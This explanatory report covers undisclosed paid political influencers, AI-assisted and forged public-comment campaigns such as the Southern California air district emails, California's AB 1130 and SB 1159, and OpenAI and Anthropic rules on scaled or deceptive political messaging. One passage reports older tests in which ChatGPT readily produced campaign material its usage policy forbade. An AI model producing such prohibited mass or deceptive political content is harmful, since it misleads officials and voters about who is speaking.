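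A bill in Congress would require disclaimers on online content that political committees pay for. The House version dates from June (Bill Sponsor, *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act*, 2026). The Senate had not voted on its own version by late September (Infobae, *California estrena la primera ley con sanción real para influencers que ocultan*, 2026).

### What California and Texas require

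Only California and Texas require creators to disclose payments from political campaigns, according to *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026). The Texas campaign regulator adopted its rule in 2024, the year after an agency with conservative ties paid creators to defend the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, during his impeachment. Infobae describes the rule's enforcement as limited.

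California's disclosure requirement dates from a 2023 law. If a campaign committee pays somebody to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure, the post must say so legibly, or audibly if it is a recording. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1130* (2026) reproduces the law's model disclaimer: "The author was paid by [name of committee] in connection with this posting." The committee must tell the person it pays about this requirement. Committee employees who post on their own accounts are exempt if the only cost is their working time, unless such posting is their main job. In California, a creator paid to post by the bus levy campaign would need a disclaimer, while a press officer who posted about the levy from her own account probably wouldn't.

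The 2023 law had no penalty for leaving out the disclaimer. The state's regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), could only ask a court to order the creator to add it, and the order might not come until after the election.

AB 1130 changed that. The bill was about recruiting dental students until June 2026, when legislators replaced its text. It passed 79–0 and 40–0 (Nakano 2026, *Legislative Update*), and Governor Newsom signed it on 19 September. The FPPC will be able to fine violators up to $5,000 per violation, and a violation can also be a misdemeanour. The creator and the committee will be jointly liable, so the regulator can collect the whole fine from either. The penalties start on 1 January 2027, too late for the November midterms, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Liability For Undisclosed Paid Political Influencers*.

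Stan (2026) points out in *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* that the duty applies only if the money comes from a campaign committee. It probably wouldn't apply to a group that pays for videos about a political issue if the videos don't mention a candidate or ballot measure.

### Sixty offers on condition of silence

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily influencers would hide a payment. In October 2026, it emailed 60 political influencers in the United States under the name of a made-up consulting firm. The emails offered up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate's positions, on condition that the influencer didn't tell viewers about the money. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the condition, according to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). Five declined.

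The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) states that 35% "agree" to the deal, which slightly overstates an expression of interest. Nine influencers or their representatives, 15% of those contacted, later confirmed explicitly that they would conceal the payment, according to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026). But interested influencers outnumbered those who declined by four to one, and the 34 who did neither may include people who never read the email.

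The test measured willingness to hide a payment, so it can't show what share of real political posts are paid for and unlabelled. Hiding the payment would probably have been legal, since the offer concerned a federal race. Taking the money would have broken TikTok's ban on paid political posts, even if the posts were labelled.

### Tom Steyer's campaign for governor

Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, spent more than $215 million of his own money running for governor of California in 2026 and lost in the June primary. Before the vote, CalMatters found in campaign filings that his campaign had paid over $123,400 to at least eight influencers and over $870,000 to an agency that solicits creators. Later filings listed about $400,000 for Carlos Espina, who has 14 million TikTok followers, according to L.A. TACO's *Tom Steyer Paid Influencers Up To Six Figures For Undisclosed Political Ads* (2026).

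In May, two political influencers, Beatrice Gomberg and Kaitlyn Hennessy, noticed new accounts that praised Steyer in very similar words. Gomberg and Hennessy supported his rival Xavier Becerra but said Becerra's campaign hadn't paid them. They complained to the FPPC that creators had not disclosed payments from Steyer's campaign and that the campaign had not told them to. Reporters reviewed the posts and also found disclosures missing (Los Angeles Times, *The Steyer campaign pays influencers. Their posts don't always make that clear*, 2026). The campaign called the complaint baseless. It later said that it had told creators to disclose and that they were responsible for doing so (Semafor, *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse at how secret money distorts American*).

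At least one creator backs up the campaign. Shaka Smith, who has over 700,000 Instagram followers, told Austin that the campaign had informed him of the disclosure requirement. He opened his video by saying that it was an ad and that he wished more political content began that way.

Steyer's campaign paid $5,000 to the agency of Maggie Reed, a satirist with about half a million followers. Reed said she had signed an agreement that barred her from disclosing the payment. She met Steyer in March, posted a video of the meeting and later deleted it. The campaign replied that it had paid for the meeting and let her decide whether to post anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Influencer files complaint against Steyer campaign, alleging violations* (2026).

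Steyer's campaign had already filed its own complaint, accusing Reed of hiding payments for videos that praised Becerra. Reed said that nobody had paid her for the videos and that she meant what she said in them. If that is true, even a well-funded rival campaign couldn't tell her sincere posts from paid ones.

By late September, the FPPC had closed one investigation into Steyer's campaign and still had another open, Infobae reported. At the end of October, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) wrote in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that the commission had closed the case without fines. They didn't say why, and it isn't clear whether both investigations were over by then.

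The lack of fines doesn't show that the creators included the disclaimer, because the law at the time exempted them from any penalty for leaving it out. It may be slightly better evidence that the campaign complied, because the exemption didn't mention the committee's separate duty to inform creators, and the FPPC could perhaps have fined the campaign for neglecting that duty.

### The case for paid creators

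Paid creators may sincerely hold the views they post. Smith was undecided until a friend, also paid by the campaign, suggested that he look into Steyer, and he found that he liked Steyer's plan to raise taxes on billionaires. Coffee & Covid's *PAID PER POST* (2026) quotes remarks to the New York Times by Josh Greene, a progressive creator with nearly 800,000 followers, who said he turns down money from anyone he disagrees with. Steyer's campaign argued that creators make their living from content and deserve pay for their work.

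This is a good answer to the charge that paid creators are lying about their opinions, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't mention the money. "The issue is not that creators are being paid," Hennessy told L.A. TACO. A viewer who knows about the payment can still decide that Smith means what he says. Payment also affects which sincere opinions people hear, because a rich campaign can find 50 creators who already agree with it and pay them all to speak in the same week.

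Compulsory labels also face a free-speech objection. The advertising industry argued that SB 1050, California's law on synthetic performers, "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). That law doesn't cover paid creators, but a similar argument applies to them. The state would be making a speaker add words she didn't choose, which might lead her audience to discount an honest opinion. US courts generally protect political speech more strongly than advertising, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for a group's election-related adverts while striking down limits on corporate political spending.

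Adding a sentence about who paid seems a light burden, and the evidence on whether it puts audiences off is mixed. Some of the studies that Ershov and colleagues review found that disclosure makes influencers lose trust or followers, while others found that it increases engagement for some influencers. The penalties are a more serious worry for small creators, because a $5,000 fine is a lot for somebody who earned $30 from a post. Dustin Torreverde, a Californian creator who has never taken campaign money, told Austin that people like him would struggle to pay for a lawyer.

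### Real people who fail the disclosure test

Bensinger and Thompson (2026) reported in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* that a progressive group paid more than 100 creators up to about $30 per post for videos about the cost of living. One creator, who called himself Drew, appeared to be a young man struggling with grocery bills near Dallas. He was from Utah, and he later admitted that he didn't live in Texas and that all of it "was paid for". One of his videos got nearly 3 million views.

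Drew was a real person who showed his own face on screen, but his Texan life was invented, like the nurse in the levy comments. Reed was also real and, by her account, hid only a payment, while Smith hid nothing. A registered agency with real clients and a real budget could have asked an AI model to write a script for any of the three.

Users can't be sorted into legitimate marketers who disclose and deceivers who don't, because the two groups overlap. If every undisclosed payment counts as deception, most of the sponsored posts in the Twitter study are deceptive, though many presumably come from people who like the product. If a real speaker is enough to make a message legitimate, Drew counts as legitimate, and so do the secret contracts at Chorus. Even a provider that has confirmed that its customer is a genuine agency can't assume that the agency's creators will label their posts.

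## When does a mass letter-writing campaign stop speaking for real people?

Unlike a paid creator, who knows what she has posted, a supporter may never have seen the letter an advocacy group sends in her name. The natural test of whether the letter speaks for her is whether she consented to it. This test is the same for one letter or 20,000, but the official who receives the letters can't tell from reading them who consented.

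### From a contact list to a letter

Advocacy groups and lobbyists often run letter campaigns through specialist software platforms. One of the companies that sell them is CiviClick, based in Washington, D.C. Its guide *Grassroots Advocacy Software 101* describes most of the steps:

1. The client loads a list of names, email addresses and street addresses, and divides it by location, interests and past activity. If the list is too short, CiviClick can advertise to likely sympathisers.
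2. The client writes a default message, and AI can produce variants of it. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, said in Campaigns and Elections' *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy* that a letter could be more conservative or more progressive, happy or angry, or written the way people speak in South Boston.
3. The platform contacts the people on the list and directs them to a web page.
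4. The page asks for the supporter's details and perhaps a question or two, such as how a tax rise would affect her budget. The software builds a letter from her answers.
5. The supporter reads the letter, changes it if she likes, and presses send.
6. The platform uses her address to find the right official and delivers the letter. The client sees what share of people started and finished.

The supporter consents at step 5. Until then the campaign only has her details in a database, and signing up for a newsletter or an earlier petition isn't consent to a letter she hasn't seen. A good action page also states where the letter will go. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, for example, warns that a public agency will receive the message and may put it in the public record.

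A dishonest operator could skip step 5 and the official would receive the same email, because a name, an address and a default message are enough to produce a finished letter.

One Click Politics, a competitor of CiviClick, advertises a "Message Rotator" that varies the wording so that legislators' staff are less likely to flag a message as a form email. That helps a supporter who has her own reasons and wants somebody to read them. But officials could also tell from identical wording that somebody had organised the letters, and varying it removes that clue.

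### 20,000 emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold and set a target for heat pumps to reach 90% of heater sales by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

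Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to run the email campaign. He and Clevinger described it in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached over half a million people from its own database, roughly 25 for every email the district received. After the district amended the rules, CiviClick had to run a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000, and some people may have written twice.

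Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed results. A company can promise to contact a certain number of people, but it can't know how many will agree to write. A guarantee gives a vendor a reason to be careless about consent, though it isn't evidence of forgery.

The story became a scandal in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times published *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. The article initially reported that an AI-powered platform had generated the emails. Clevinger then told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although clients were using it in other campaigns. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger said confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining how the comments were generated or how the company found the people who supposedly sent them.

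Klink didn't answer questions about who paid for the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a prominent opponent of the rules, but that doesn't show that the utility funded them.

Some emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Both could be innocent, since a supporter may press send without reading closely and a platform may send everyone's letters from its own address. Staff also examined language patterns and metadata but didn't definitively conclude that AI had written the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

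Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also faced other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that a US attorney had threatened a legal challenge and that about 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about costs. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents.

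### What five replies can show

The district contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three had no knowledge of theirs.

If those five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of denials would run from about 15% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the five chose to reply, and somebody who discovers that a stranger has used her name has more reason to answer than somebody who sent a letter and forgot about it. The share of denials could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent their letters, to 98.8%, if none of them had.

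If only 1% of the letters were unauthorised and everyone whose name had been misused answered the district, a sample of 172 would still produce three or more denials about a quarter of the time. The check is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is almost no help in estimating how many of the 20,000 letters were genuine. A coalition of county and city associations nevertheless told legislators that "many" people had denied their letters, in a statement quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026).

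A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they hadn't sent emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). That makes seven denials out of nine, but the Sierra Club had campaigned for the rules, so its campaigner's calls were not a neutral survey. Clevinger suggested that the people who denied their letters to the district might have forgotten them. That's a fair point, since the task takes a minute, but a record of when each person pressed send would be better evidence than memory.

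In 2025, two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on the emails hadn't sent them. The emails were part of a campaign that used CiviClick.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March. No prosecutor appears to have announced a finding since.

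### 85 emails in the Bay Area

The officials' request also covered a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district was working on its own rule to phase out gas water heaters. According to Sierra Club (2026), the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by a business group, the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email the district's board. Speak4 advertises custom letters written with AI. The Bay Area Council denied that this campaign used AI.

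The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people whose names were on the emails, and ten said they hadn't written them. "This was forged," one said. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) puts the number of emails at 85 or more and attributes all of them to the software company. The denials support a narrower claim. If they are accurate and there were 85 emails, at least ten, or about 12%, were unauthorised, which is a much firmer minimum than three letters out of 20,000.

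Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had reported on the emails in March, so the payment came too late to be good evidence of who funded them. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for.

In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. On 4 November the board kept the rule but moved its start date to January 2028 and added flexibility for low-income households.

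The rule's supporters sent far more messages than its opponents did through Speak4. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) reports 9,394 petition signatures and 1,262 personalised messages. The personalised messages alone were about 15 times the 85 disputed emails. An official who treated high volume as a sign of fakery would have suspected the wrong campaign. The figures come from the Sierra Club itself, but no one has reported supporters denying that they sent their messages.

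### Eighteen million fake comments in 2017

The largest known case of fake public comments predates modern AI models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

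About 8.5 million of the comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on repealing net neutrality rules came from a pro-repeal campaign secretly funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired marketing firms called lead generators, which collect people's contact details, often in return for prizes or gift cards. The firms were supposed to ask people for permission to submit comments in their names. Most of the firms made up the answers instead, impersonating millions of real people. New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this, although they had missed many warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay about $4.4 million in penalties.

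A 19-year-old college student submitted about 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that made up names and addresses. According to the attorney general, about 1.6 million more comments were also submitted under invented identities, but investigators couldn't identify their source.

The broadband campaign more closely resembles the California cases, because the client paid for real supporters and a contractor controlled the evidence that they had agreed. James's office could demand the contractors' records, while an air district that emails 172 people and waits for replies has much less evidence.

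### Can officials tell who wrote a letter?

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written letters would pass as human-written. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the others in the same style. The emails covered six issues, including gun control, health care and schools.

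Legislators' offices answered about 17% of the human-written emails and about 15% of those written by GPT-3, with no measurable gap on some issues. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would probably close any gap.

A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since many offices answer whatever looks like constituent mail. The experiment also measured whether legislators could spot AI writing, not whether the sender had agreed to the letter. A supporter may have asked for the AI's help and a forger can write without it, so even a perfect AI detector couldn't have shown the South Coast district which of its 20,000 emails were genuine.

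### What California banned

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times story appeared, and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text, which bans anyone from knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. The ban covers letters sent in a real resident's name without consent, and its wording also seems to cover letters from invented residents.

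The new ban would not cover a forger who used no AI. If CiviClick is telling the truth about how it produced the 20,000 emails, the ban would not have applied to them even if all of them had been sent without consent, though other laws on fraud or impersonation might. A client who doesn't ask how a vendor got its letters could also argue that it never "knowingly" misrepresented anybody. The section containing the ban sets no penalty. The Los Angeles Times reported that CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies.

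The law also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" under California's rules on public meetings, public records and rulemaking, so an agency doesn't have to give a bot time to speak at a public meeting. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if "the volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

Cabaldon reasoned that the effort of writing to the government shows how much people care. If AI reduces that effort to nothing, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" But the volume condition concerns each person's own engagement, so a campaign in which 20,000 residents each approve one letter appears to satisfy it. A resident who has an AI agent file 400 comments in her own name probably doesn't, although she has deceived nobody about who she is. The law doesn't define ordinary participation, and a person can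 lose this protection without breaking the ban on false representation.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) sets out their objections. Oakland Privacy pointed out that advocates legitimately submit thousands or even millions of comments, and that officials would have no clear criteria for telling these from fraud. Doing so accurately would probably require invading commenters' privacy. California's open-meetings law for local government lets people comment anonymously or under an alias.

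The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore her comment or her request for records. It also worried that officials might have to interrogate people to find out whether they were human, which would discourage people from taking part. Both groups argued that agencies could already narrow or refuse excessive records requests.

Legislators added the ban on false representation and the protection for personal use after these objections. The changes answer part of the complaint, because a resident who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her letter is now explicitly protected, but they don't tell officials how to identify letters like hers. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that big AI providers must offer under the state's AI Transparency Act, but that act doesn't cover text, so the tools don't have to work on emails.

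Checking consent directly would be more useful. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Emailing a confirmation link to each named person would catch a forger who used somebody's real email address, but a forger who supplied his own addresses could confirm the letters himself. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who wants investigations of both California campaigns, told Planning Magazine that more safeguards would also discourage real people from commenting.

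### Four letters about the bus levy

Imagine that the city council invites letters on the bus levy, and that an advocacy group has a night nurse called Marta on its mailing list. The council could receive four kinds of letter:

| Letter | Who stands behind it | What the council may get wrong | SB 1159's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta sends the group's standard text | Marta | Very little, since the repeated wording reveals a campaign | Doesn't apply |
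| Marta approves a version that AI wrote from her answers | Marta | It may think she wrote unprompted | Doesn't apply |
| The group sends a letter in Marta's name without asking | The group | It counts a resident who never spoke | Applies if the group knowingly used AI |
| The group signs a letter "Denise", a nurse it made up | The group | It counts a resident who doesn't exist | Applies if the group knowingly used AI |

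The last three letters could contain the same words. The second and third differ in whether the residents consented. Consent makes the count useful to the council, because 5,000 approved letters represent 5,000 residents who were willing to press send. Those residents may care less than 5,000 people who each wrote their own letter. Whether the volume of letters can wrong the council without deceiving it is a separate question.

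Even with consent, the second letter isn't fully transparent, because the council can't see that a group organised it or who funds the group. The platform could fix much of this by adding a line at the bottom, such as "Sent through the Yes on Buses campaign", but that would make the letter easier to discount, which clients pay the platform to avoid.

A false name alone doesn't put a letter in the fourth row. If Marta is afraid of her employer and signs as Denise, one real resident has still written to the council. The third letter also does harm that the fourth doesn't, by putting an opinion in the public record under Marta's name. She may hold the opposite view, and she might learn of the letter only if a council member writes back to thank her.

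## Do AI companies forbid deception, or volume?

An advocacy group that uses AI to write letters to the city council also has to follow the rules of the company that runs the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid letters from invented people, but their rules differ on messages that a campaign signs openly. OpenAI forbids mass-producing these for an election or a ballot measure, even if they are honest. Anthropic had an even broader ban until September 2025, but now allows such messages if they don't deceive anyone.

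The two companies' rules are more similar for commercial messages, where both mainly forbid deception. An agency may ask ChatGPT for 300 captions praising a cargo bike, but not for 300 praising the bus levy.

### What OpenAI counts as campaigning

OpenAI's general usage policy bans political campaigning but doesn't define it. A help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines it as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, in text, sound or pictures, even if the messages only imply which side to take. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to mass-produce campaign emails, texts, posts or comments, to choose which voter gets which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. The texting firms that sell chatbots in a candidate's voice would therefore have to use another company's model.

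OpenAI's ban applies to segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", so a campaign can't avoid it by having staff read every message. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, human review can exempt the same email from an AI label. OpenAI's ban also covers all users, so it applies to a retired driver who generates 300 posts supporting the levy on his own initiative as well as to the campaign's consultants.

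Campaigns may use ChatGPT mainly for office work, such as writing internal memos, summarising polls and organising data. They may also use it to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds translation and "everyday writing" to the permitted uses. OpenAI updated that page on 20 October, two weeks before the US midterms, and confirmed the ban on scaled messaging.

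Audience size can't be the only test. A candidate may read a ChatGPT-drafted speech to ten million television viewers, but the same words in a mass email to 5,000 supporters would be campaign messaging. OpenAI seems to want a person between the model and the voter who does more than approve the text.

Unlike the US federal rule on email disclaimers, OpenAI's rule doesn't put a number on "scaled". OpenAI only advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages in bulk or sends them automatically. A consultant who has ChatGPT write 240 texts for different audiences is clearly doing that. A press officer who asks for one fundraising email and sends it to a million people is a harder case. She could call it everyday writing, but campaign emails are among the banned examples, and she is distributing this one at scale. A vague limit prevents campaigns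 from staying just below it, but it also leaves careful campaigns unsure what is allowed.

The levy campaigner who tests 200 invented comments on a survey panel may be breaking the rule too, because the definition covers generating messages as well as distributing them, and the banned examples include creating fake comments. Her test might still count as research for internal use, which OpenAI allows, since she prints only one of the arguments. If OpenAI does apply the ban to her, it treats her and the man with 200 fake accounts alike, and doesn't need to tell them apart.

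Letters to regulators are harder to classify, because OpenAI also bans lobbying but the help article defines only campaigning. The 20,000 emails about gas appliances in Southern California concerned no candidate, party or ballot measure. A group planning something similar with ChatGPT would have to guess whether OpenAI considers it lobbying. It probably is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word, even if every supporter approves her own letter.

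### Why OpenAI limits scale

According to its help article, OpenAI set the limits to allow "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". The company's election page similarly presents the ban as a measure for a time when people are still developing norms for AI in politics. The Mozilla Foundation quotes a more specific reason OpenAI gave in 2024, which was that the company was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and would not allow applications for campaigning until it knew more.

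None of these reasons depends on deception, so they apply to a signed email as much as to a fake comment. The 2024 reason supports a ban on tailored messages better than a ban on bulk ones. A campaign that sends 20 subject lines to random slices of its list is sending bulk messages without using anything it knows about the recipients. The need for time to adapt applies to both practices, but is so general that it could justify almost any restriction. OpenAI also doesn't explain what would count as having adapted, so campaigns can't tell when the ban might end.

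### From tweet generators to scaled messaging

OpenAI restricted bulk text for social media almost two years before it released ChatGPT. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) has a February 2021 entry on "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", and the entry doesn't mention politics. Earlier policies also banned political uses outright and listed fundraising emails as an example, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*.

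OpenAI first explicitly limited campaign volume in 2023, when it revised its rules to ban "generating high volumes of campaign materials" after the New York Times contacted the company about them. Kim Malfacini, who helped create the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools, "but it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." The 2023 policy also banned campaign chatbots and material aimed at particular demographic groups, with an exception for grassroots advocacy, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

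By 2024 OpenAI had dropped the phrase about high volumes and banned campaigning and lobbying in general, with demographic targeting as its example. The October 2025 version is even shorter and lists campaigning and lobbying on the same line as election interference. Someone who read only that line could think OpenAI had gone back to banning all campaign work. OpenAI restored the focus on scale in its 2026 help article, so Malfacini's remark is again a fair summary of the rule.

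Early enforcement was weak. In 2023 OpenAI was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text about elections or lobbying, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. The same year, the Washington Post found that ChatGPT still readily broke the campaign rules. The Mozilla Foundation later generated personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. These tests are old, and they show only that the model would write a few adverts, not whether OpenAI would have noticed an account that asked for thousands.

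A second OpenAI document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says one of its principles commits ChatGPT to being objective by default and not steering users towards a political view. This protects the person typing, but not the residents who may later read that person's 300 comments. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec also barred models from exploiting a particular group's traits to manipulate its political views, but allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience. A model that followed those editions could therefore write a campaign email for a customer even though the usage policy forbids the customer to mass-produce it.

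### Product copy

An advert for a bike falls under a clause of OpenAI's usage policy that bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", not under the campaign rule. Spam is the only item on that list that has much to do with volume, and OpenAI doesn't define it there. Few people would call it spam if a brand posted 300 different captions on its own account over a year, but more might if it posted all 300 in an afternoon under strangers' videos.

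The same clause covers the ChatGPT-written comments that TruHeight, the supplement company, allegedly posted from fake profiles. Even one comment from an invented parent is deceit, so OpenAI could object to the comments regardless of their number. It is less clear whether the clause covers hidden payment, which it doesn't mention, but an ambassador who hides her pay from buyers is arguably deceiving them. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which covers an agent that can act on websites for a user, bars deceiving others "for financial gain or manipulation", and hidden payment could fit that description.

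### How Anthropic dropped its campaign ban

Anthropic's September 2023 policy banned coordinated inauthentic behaviour and misleading comments or reviews. It also banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) called this "a cautious approach", which the company took because generative AI was relatively new.

The ban was most explicit in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June. Users could not promote a political candidate, party, issue or position, or ask for votes, money or public support for a political entity. They also could not lobby officials or try to sway public opinion on specific legislation. The rule applied regardless of volume, so a single signed fundraising email broke it and, on a literal reading, so did one letter to a newspaper in favour of the bus levy. Fake reviews and spam came under separate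 clauses on fraud, so an agency could still write openly commercial copy.

Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic agreed in its *Usage policy update* (2025), and from 15 September 2025 it restricted only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters. Campaigns could now write signed emails with Claude, but could not use it for "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The new policy also banned "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", which was close to a limit on volume.

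Anthropic has since removed both phrases. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the older one still applied to campaigns in that election. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two versions. According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), the targeting ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or telling people how to correct a mistake on a postal ballot. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) notes that the current policy still bans deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data.

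### What Anthropic now calls deception

Anthropic's current usage policy has a new section on deceptive campaigns. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the rules were scattered across several sections. The new section applies to deception "whether political or commercial".

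Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to create fake personas or accounts in order to mislead people about who is speaking, how widely a view is held, or whether they are talking to a human. Its examples include sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. Because the rule covers only personas meant to mislead, it doesn't apply to the levy campaigner's survey panel. She invents 200 residents but doesn't try to convince anyone that they exist. The man with 200 accounts breaks the rule because he is trying to pass them off as real people, and he would break it even if he had only two.

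Another clause bans hiding the sponsorship of messages meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. This goes further than US federal election law, which lets campaigns pay influencers who don't disclose the payment. If a congressional campaign uses Claude to write one script for a paid creator whose contract forbids her to reveal the payment, the arrangement may be legal, but it breaks Anthropic's rule.

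OpenAI might allow that script because it is a single text that a person will deliver, and scripts are among the permitted examples. OpenAI could still object that the secrecy is deceitful, but its campaign rules have no clause about hidden sponsors. Anthropic may therefore be stricter than OpenAI about one secretly sponsored video, even though OpenAI is stricter about a signed email in 300 versions.

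The sponsorship clause is harder to apply to products. Its phrase "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers" sounds more like politics, though a shopper choosing a bike is a decision-maker in a sense. Anthropic has two other grounds for objecting to undisclosed ambassadors. It bans using "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide a common source, which could describe 50 employees who post the marketing team's captions without mentioning their jobs. It also bans breaking the law, and undisclosed endorsements can be illegal in the United States, Britain and the EU.

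Users may not build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns either. A software firm that writes an account-management system for the man with 200 accounts would break this rule even if Claude never wrote a comment. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* separately bans artificial engagement and managing multiple accounts to evade detection, which would apply if the man also asked an AI agent to post the comments.

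### Does silence about AI count as hiding it?

Anthropic still has one rule that mentions scale. Users may not generate automated messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A campaign breaks the rule only if it sends messages at scale and conceals that they come from an AI, so 300 messages that openly come from an AI don't break it. But a typical fundraising email has the campaign's name in the footer and no mention of AI. If leaving AI out counts as concealing it, many campaigns that write mass emails with Claude could be breaking the rule.

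The narrower reading, that a campaign breaks the rule only if it actively misleads people, seems more likely. Anthropic requires chatbots that talk to the public to identify themselves as AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. It has no similar requirement for emails, and it would be odd to impose one only through the word "conceal". A staff member who chooses and sends the emails could also argue that they aren't automated messages.

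The policy that took effect in 2025 came closer to a general labelling rule. It classed media content that a user generated and published automatically as high-risk. High-risk uses could require human review and disclosure that AI was used, although Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* indicates that the review requirement concerned advice and decisions that directly affect people. It may never have covered an ordinary advert. The current policy does not list publishing as high-risk.

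Suggested letters are a harder case than emails. If Marta approves an AI-written letter to the council, the sender is real and the opinion is hers. But an advocacy platform may vary thousands of such letters so that officials won't recognise them as form letters. The platform could say it was hiding the template and not the AI, but that distinction is weak when the AI wrote the variations, and Anthropic's wording doesn't clearly settle the matter.

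### Google, Microsoft and Meta

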